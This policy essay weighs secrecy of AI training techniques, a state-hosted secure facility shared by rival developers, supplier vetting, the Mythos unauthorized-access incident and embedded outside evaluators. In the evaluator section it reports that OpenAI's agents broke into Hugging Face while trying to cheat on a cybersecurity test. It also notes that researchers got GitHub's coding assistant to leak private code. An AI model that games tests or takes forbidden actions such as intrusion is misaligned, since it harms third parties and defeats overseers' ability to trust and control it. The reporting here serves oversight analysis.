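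The finding suggests that a small developer depends more on its secrets than a large one does. A large developer's main advantage is its chips, which it keeps even if a spy learns its methods. A small developer that competes by training good models cheaply could lose most of its advantage if someone revealed its methods in a single conversation.

*Keeping Up with the GPTs*, by the AI research group Epoch AI, notes that when two developers gain equally from the same technique, the gap in their effective computing power doesn't change. If a large developer has 20 times as much computing power as a small one, and the small one finds a private technique that makes its training three times as efficient, the effective gap shrinks to about seven to one. If the large developer then learns the technique, the gap returns to 20 to one. A leak to a domestic rival may therefore do the small developer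 more commercial harm than a leak to a foreign state.

### Whether full secrecy is worth the cost

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the best-known case for protecting these secrets early in *Situational Awareness* (2024). Model weights stolen today will soon be out of date, but developers may already be finding the techniques behind much more powerful future models. He therefore argues that those techniques need strong protection years before the weights do. He thinks stealing them could be worth as much to China as having a computing cluster ten or more times larger.

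He also believes the task is manageable. Thousands of people had access to the most important secrets when he wrote, but he estimates that only dozens at each company need to know the details of a particular breakthrough. He compares AI developers with quantitative trading firms, which keep their secrets even though an employee could destroy a firm's advantage in an hour's conversation. The comparison is less reassuring for developers in California, who can't use non-competes as trading firms elsewhere can.

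Brundage expects that protecting a large share of algorithmic secrets would cost too much, because people can remember them and pass them on in a sentence or two. He would focus on protecting weights instead. A stolen technique is useful only to someone with chips to run it on, and governments can control chips more easily than ideas. He accepts that some secrets are worth protecting for a time, so he and Aschenbrenner disagree mainly about how many to protect.

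The value of secrecy to a developer depends largely on how much security slows its research. Suppose secrecy gives a developer a four-month lead over a rival that works at full speed. If security slows the developer's research by 10%, it loses 1.2 months of that lead each year, and the lead is gone in a little over three years. If security slows research by half, the lead is gone in eight months. Aschenbrenner uses the example of a 10% slowdown, which he considers worthwhile for the country if every developer accepts it. Brundage describes a company that acts alone and slows its research by half. A small tenant could be closer to Brundage's case if it followed the host's rules while rivals outside the facility did not.

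Later events don't settle the argument. In 2024 Aschenbrenner predicted that American developers would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. That period has passed without public proof that they did, but a successful theft might never become public. R1 showed that a Chinese company, DeepSeek, could reproduce an important technique within months. If DeepSeek did so independently, as it says, stricter secrecy at OpenAI might have delayed R1 but probably wouldn't have prevented it.

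The evidence supports protecting a short list of techniques that no released product has revealed and that rivals are unlikely to find soon. A small developer could keep that list at ISL3 or above and train its weights at SL5. But its host might not allow this arrangement, because the draft SL5 standard also covers research that would help an adversary build a comparable model.

### Rivals under one roof

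A host could still take over useful parts of the work. It could build soundproof rooms, search them for microphones, and give each tenant its own document store with encryption keys that the host doesn't hold. It could also test whether the barriers between a tenant's compartments work, and teach staff to recognise elicitation using real cases from several companies. The costs of these measures are mostly fixed, so small tenants would gain most.

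The facility would also bring competitors together, and they would be interested in each other's techniques even if no foreign spy got in. A researcher who overheard a rival's complaint in the canteen could learn which approach had failed and perhaps save months of work. RAND's study is written for a single organisation and doesn't cover rival tenants, but its rules for compartments offer some guidance if each tenant is treated as a compartment.

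At ISL4, the most sensitive compartments share as few databases, file systems and services as possible. At ISL5, the most important ones also use different suppliers, so that one compromised manufacturer doesn't expose them all. Both rules reduce the savings from a shared facility, where the host would like to buy one kind of chip and run one set of services for everyone.

Support staff are a particular problem because they work with several tenants. A technician who helps one tenant fix a failed training run may see its error messages and learn how the tenant divides the work among thousands of chips. If another tenant has the same trouble, the technician will be tempted to pass on the solution. The host could let technicians share what they learn about faults in its own hardware but forbid them to discuss a tenant's methods, though the two may be hard to separate in practice.

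The ISL5 rule against working across compartments would require a separate support team for each tenant. If five tenants could share 40 technicians but separate teams would need 20 each, the host would have to employ 100. At $300,000 per person, the extra 60 would cost $18 million a year. Split equally, that is $3.6 million per tenant, or 0.36% of the small developer's budget and less than 0.02% of the large one's.

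Sharing the 40 technicians has a different drawback. They would more than double the number of people close to the secrets of a 30-person team, but add only 4% to a research staff of 1,000. If technicians were as likely to leak as researchers, the small team's yearly risk of a leak would rise from 26% to about 50%. With 20 technicians of its own instead, the risk would be about 40%. These figures exaggerate the danger, because most technicians would see only fragments of a technique. Even so, a very small developer might keep its techniques more secret in its own office than in the state's building.

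Shared software could also leak secrets. In 2025 researchers showed that an attacker could make GitHub's coding assistant reveal code from private repositories. If a host offered all its tenants one assistant with access to all their code, a similar flaw could expose every tenant's methods to the others. Each tenant would need a separate copy that has no access to other tenants' work and isn't trained on it.

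Technicians may also take jobs with tenants. The host could require them to wait before working for a different tenant, much as ISL5 suggests a cooling-off period for people who change compartments. The host would find it harder to impose such a rule on the tenants' own researchers, because they would meet their competitors every day and, in California, could accept a job offer from one of them the same week.

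## Access by contractors, cloud partners and outside evaluators

The host's technicians are only one group of outsiders who see a tenant's work. A developer also relies on suppliers, customers, investors and reviewers, many of whom handle something a foreign intelligence service would want.

The draft SL5 standard is organised by type of safeguard, so the table below infers which safeguards suit which partner.

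| Partner | What it needs | Inside the state facility? | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip makers | Error logs, faulty machines, sometimes the program that caused the fault | Yes | Escorts, inspection of replacement parts |
| Cloud companies | Weights to serve customers, everyday office files | No | Confidential computing, contract terms |
| Data-labelling firms | Answers from unreleased models, instructions for judging them | Usually not | Limits on what the tenant sends out, screening of what comes back |
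| Software suppliers | Permission to install and update programs | Only for software used there | Approved package library |
| Safety evaluators | Models, training records, staff to interview | Partly | Named and screened individuals, supervised rooms |
| Large customers | Early use of a finished model | No | Accounts tied to particular people and devices |
| Investors | Finances and plans, sometimes a board seat | No | Checks on foreign ownership, limits on technical detail |

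A chip maker's engineer who comes to repair a rack needs a SenL-5 escort like any other visitor. Secrets are harder to protect when a fault appears only while the tenant's own program is running. The tenant must then either show the engineer that program or write a simpler one that triggers the same fault without revealing the tenant's methods.

Data-labelling firms employ people to judge a model's answers, as in RLHF. Sending the answers out takes little bandwidth. If labellers compare 100,000 pairs of answers of 1,000 tokens each, the text comes to 0.8 GB, less than a thousandth the size of a 1 TB model. But labellers can see from the answers what an unreleased model can do, and from their instructions what its developer is trying to improve. Their judgements then return as outside data, which a bribed labeller could use to train bad behaviour into the model.

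The tenant could have the labellers work in a Red Zone instead. If one SenL-5 holder can escort four people, 100 labellers would need 25 escorts. At $400,000 each, they would cost $10 million a year, or 1% of the budget of the small developer in the earlier example. Sending out only answers from weaker models would cost much less, but those answers may not contain the strongest model's mistakes.

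### Passing duties down the supply chain

The draft describes four main ways to control suppliers. It takes most of the detail from SP 800-161, the US government's guide to supply-chain risk, and usually adds only a sentence or two of its own.

The developer keeps an inventory of its direct suppliers. Each entry lists the contract, what the supplier provides, which project uses it and how critical that project is. A firm that repairs chips near the model weights would rank far above one that supplies office chairs.

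For screening, the government's catalogue asks an outside firm that develops a system or component to list everyone authorised to work on it. The checks may cover these people's backgrounds and nationalities, as well as who owns the firm. Thiergart and colleagues add that each person should have a sensitivity level, as the developer's own staff do. Their advice mainly concerns hardware development, so a tenant would have to decide how to apply it to hundreds of temporary labellers.

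Direct suppliers must put the same security terms into their contracts with subcontractors, which extends these duties to companies the developer never deals with. The draft also calls for checks on fourth- and fifth-party suppliers, meaning the suppliers' suppliers and their suppliers in turn. If a developer has 50 direct suppliers and every firm has ten relevant suppliers of its own, there are 500 firms at the next level and 5,000 at the one after. No developer can inspect them all, so it has to trust its direct suppliers to enforce the terms. A contract lets the developer sue a careless subcontractor, but a spy may already have the data by then.

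Finally, the developer must continuously reassess suppliers against the same criteria. A supplier that was safe when it signed may since have acquired a foreign owner or moved its support desk abroad. The draft also recommends more than one source for critical components where possible, which reduces dependence on any single company but gives the developer more companies to check.

### What each partner costs

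Supplier security has a fixed cost and a cost per supplier. Someone has to maintain the inventory, write the standard contract and respond when a supplier reports a breach, however many suppliers there are. Suppose this work takes five people at $400,000 a year each, and that assessing and negotiating with each supplier costs another $40,000 a year. The small developer, with 50 suppliers, would spend $4 million a year, and the large one, with 400, would spend $18 million.

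| Yearly cost | Small developer | Large developer |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier-security team | $2 million | $2 million |
| Assessments and negotiations | $2 million | $16 million |
| Total | $4 million | $18 million |
| Share of budget | 0.4% | 0.09% |

Even costs incurred per partner take a larger share of the small developer's budget, because it has an eighth as many suppliers as the large developer but only a twentieth of the budget. A small firm still needs a payroll provider, a law firm and a cloud account.

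The small developer also has less power to impose terms. A supplier that would have to spend $3 million a year on screening its staff and changing its subcontracts might do so to keep a customer that pays it $20 million, but probably not to keep one that pays $1 million. The small developer could cover the cost itself, for 0.3% of its budget, or look for another supplier. It may benefit if the supplier has already made the changes for a large developer and offers them to everyone, but it has to wait for a large developer to ask for them, and the terms may not suit it.

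### The Mythos leak

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a limited number of companies early access to Mythos, a model it had billed as too dangerous to release, according to Fortune (2026). A handful of people in a private online forum also gained access on the day of the announcement. Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) says they kept using it regularly, though not for cybersecurity, according to Bloomberg's source.

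The unauthorized users reportedly got in with the credentials of a forum member who worked for a contractor that did evaluation work for Anthropic (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The Next Web describes the forum as a Discord channel for gathering information on unreleased models. Its members gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the access extended beyond the contractor's environment or affected its own systems.

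The reports describe unauthorised use of the model, not theft of its weights. Such use is less serious than theft, but a foreign intelligence service with the same access could have studied the model's abilities or collected its answers to train another model.

A secure training site would not have prevented this, because the contractor was using a finished model from outside. An evaluation room at the state facility probably would have, because a password for an isolated network doesn't work from home. Anthropic could also have reduced the risk without a state facility by tying the contractor's access to particular computers. Vetting might not have helped, because an interest in unreleased models is normal for someone whose job is to evaluate them.

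The flaw that researchers demonstrated in GitHub's coding assistant in 2025 is a different kind of supplier risk. A tenant that kept its training code on the isolated network, away from other companies' assistants, would not have been exposed to it. Hosting therefore protects the code and data that a tenant keeps from its suppliers, but does little for anything it shares with them.

### How evaluators now get access

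Outside evaluators long worked mainly remotely. For example, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, did not need access to the model weights to review one of Anthropic's risk reports. It used a version of the report that included five passages Anthropic removed before publication, a draft of the company's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

Some evaluators now consider that too little. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model come too late, because a model may do harm while its developer is still using it only internally. Many risks also depend on the developer's procedures, which evaluators cannot test by querying a model. The article cites an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity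 test.

In September 2026 Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match this. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started work. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as participants.

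The table compares three of these arrangements. The terms come from Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
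|---|---|---|---|
| People and time | Six people | Six people for four months | A team for six weeks from early December |
| What they can see | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see | Relevant code and data, training results, intermediate versions of models | A handful of models, selected internal tests, transcripts of earlier runs |
| Main limits | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Only agreed claims, models and periods, and staff whom OpenAI selects | OpenAI decides on any request for more |
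| Publication | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto findings | OpenAI can limit the evidence that Apollo publishes | No results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

All three teams work on the developer's premises, and METR and Transluce use computers that the developer supplies. This keeps sensitive material off the evaluators' own machines, which could otherwise become the easiest target for attackers.

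Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators, with METR in the highest. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest, where evaluators do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. A small developer could start with a tier like this, since a reviewer who reads one chapter of a risk report needs much less supervision than six people with company laptops.

The vetting that the developers have described is lighter than what the draft SL5 standard requires. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Its protocols also cover conflict disclosures and cool-off periods. Transluce's published terms don't mention the interviews with references or the regular rescreening that SenL-5 requires.

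Critics say the OpenAI arrangements fall short of Altman's promise. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of organisations but thinks the terms don't amount to employee-level access. Transluce itself says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

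### Secrecy and outside scrutiny

Outside evaluators need much of the same material that spies want. To check whether training encourages a model to deceive, an evaluator needs records of what the model tried and which attempts the developer rewarded, and those records also reveal part of the training recipe. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that this overlap has led to disputes and redactions, and that Anthropic and OpenAI worried that embedded evaluators might take secrets to rivals.

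In one compromise, Anthropic withheld model architecture from METR. This protects a valuable insight while leaving most evidence about the model's behaviour available. But if a new architecture made the model's reasoning harder to monitor, METR might have trouble finding out why.

Outside evaluators add proportionally more to the number of people who know a developer's secrets when the developer is small. On the earlier assumption of a 1% yearly chance of a leak per person, six evaluators who learned everything would raise the yearly risk of a leak from 26% to 30% in a team of 30. At a large developer that had told 50 people, the risk would rise from about 40% to 43%. Evaluators don't need to know every technique, so the real increases should be smaller.

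Developers have discussed having employees watch the evaluators as they work, and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Both measures protect secrets, but employees may speak less openly to evaluators when a colleague is listening, and the second measure would limit the supply of evaluators. If each of five tenants wanted a separate team of six, they would need 30 people from a field of small organisations that already serve the largest developers.

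Staff may also be afraid to talk to evaluators. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Whichever account is right, staff will tell evaluators less if the rules leave them unsure what they may say.

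According to Mowshowitz, the terms of Apollo Research's pilot bar Apollo from publishing information based on conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. The terms protect OpenAI from rumours and careless disclosures, but they also give the company some control over what readers learn from its staff.

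Some delay before publication is reasonable, since a report on a flaw in a model's safeguards helps attackers until the developer fixes it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, notes that OpenAI wants time to fix any problems found before publication. A fixed deadline would keep a developer from using the delay to suppress an unwelcome result.

### If the host vetted suppliers for everyone

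A host could assess common suppliers once and share the results with all its tenants. The government's catalogue already allows organisations to reuse evidence from earlier assessments and share it under agreements. The draft also recommends lists of qualified bidders and manufacturers, which a host could maintain for the whole facility.

Suppose five small tenants have 50 suppliers each, and 30 of those suppliers are the same for all five. If each tenant vetted its own suppliers, the five would carry out 250 assessments. With shared vetting, the host would assess the 30 common suppliers and each tenant its other 20, for a total of 130. At $40,000 per assessment, the combined bill would fall from $10 million to $5.2 million. If the tenants split the host's costs equally, each would save just under $1 million, or about 0.1% of a $1 billion budget.

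The host could help more by bargaining with suppliers on its tenants' behalf. Five customers that each pay a supplier $1 million can together offer it $5 million in sales, which may be enough to persuade it to spend $3 million on better security. A government could add its own purchases to the total. This would mainly help small tenants, since large ones can already impose terms on suppliers.

If the host vets suppliers for all tenants, one wrong approval exposes every tenant. The host also can't judge how each tenant uses an approved supplier. A labelling firm may be trustworthy enough to see answers from an old model but not from an unreleased one, and only the tenant knows which model's answers it has sent. Each tenant would still need some supplier-security staff of its own.

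### An evaluation room on site

Evaluators could work in a sealed room at the state facility, using the host's computers. A separate room for six people would cost about $2 million to build, based on the earlier estimate for secure offices, and three-quarters of that cost would be fixed. The host could include the room in the building for less, but evaluators working for rival tenants would need separate rooms or have to use the same room in different weeks.

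The host could also keep a pool of already vetted evaluators. A Top Secret clearance takes 243 days on average, twice as long as Apollo's pilot and nearly six times as long as Transluce's. Without prior vetting, six evaluators would need two SenL-5 escorts, who would cost $800,000 for a full year, or 0.08% of the small developer's budget and 0.004% of the large one's. A pool limited to US citizens would exclude some qualified evaluators.

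Paying evaluators is another reason to involve the state. Anthropic pays Accenture, its first embedded evaluator, directly, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that the two were already business partners. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer they assess. Transluce avoids the problem by taking no payment from OpenAI, but not every evaluator can afford to do that. A team of six at $500,000 each would cost $3 million a year, or 0.3% of the small developer's budget and 0.015% of the large one's. If the host chose and paid the evaluators, the developer would avoid much of this fixed cost and lose its influence over who assesses it.

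Outside evaluators would find it harder to work at a state-hosted site than in a developer's office. The rules for the tenant's own code would also apply to their software, including tools that read the weights directly, such as those Goodfire uses to study a model's internals. This would slow researchers who need to follow up a surprising result with more questions.

A large investigation would also be harder on an isolated network, where evaluators could use only the AI models already installed. The team that examined the Hugging Face incident had only six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), and had so much material that it delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong or missing key details. If the only installed model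 were the tenant's own, evaluators would be relying on the system under investigation. To avoid this, the host would have to install another developer's model, which that developer might not allow.

Evaluators working on site would also lack evidence held elsewhere. Training logs and earlier versions of the model are in the data centre, but the staff who decided to ignore a warning are probably in the tenant's office. To understand such decisions, evaluators need interviews and internal messages, and the host can guarantee access to these only if it requires the tenant to cooperate as a condition of using the facility.

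State involvement could make it harder for outside evaluators to publish their reports, since the developer would check them for trade secrets and the host for information useful to spies. A government that had spent billions on the facility might also not want its failures made public. To limit these problems, the host could restrict redactions to written categories, set a deadline for its decisions and let evaluators say publicly when a redaction weakens their evidence.

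### Partners the host can't reach

Large customers are the clearest gap. They use the finished model in their own offices, on computers they manage, and they have contractors too. Jungco (2026), in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI*, names Apple and Goldman Sachs among the companies that received Mythos. A small developer has little leverage over how companies of that size supervise their staff. It could require approved devices for early access and watch for unusual use, but a customer that dislikes those terms can buy from someone else.

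If the tenant serves its model commercially, the cloud companies it uses also remain outside the host's facility. Labelling firms whose staff work from home in several countries are outside it too. The host could approve these firms in advance and help write their contracts, but its guards and isolated network wouldn't protect anything the tenant sent them.

The state could at least check who a developer's investors are, much as officials already look at foreign ownership before granting a company a facility clearance. That check can't control what a founder tells an investor who asks why the next model will be better. A large developer with established sales can refuse to answer in detail, but a small one that has to raise money before its first hosted training run may have little to show investors except the techniques it needs to keep secret.
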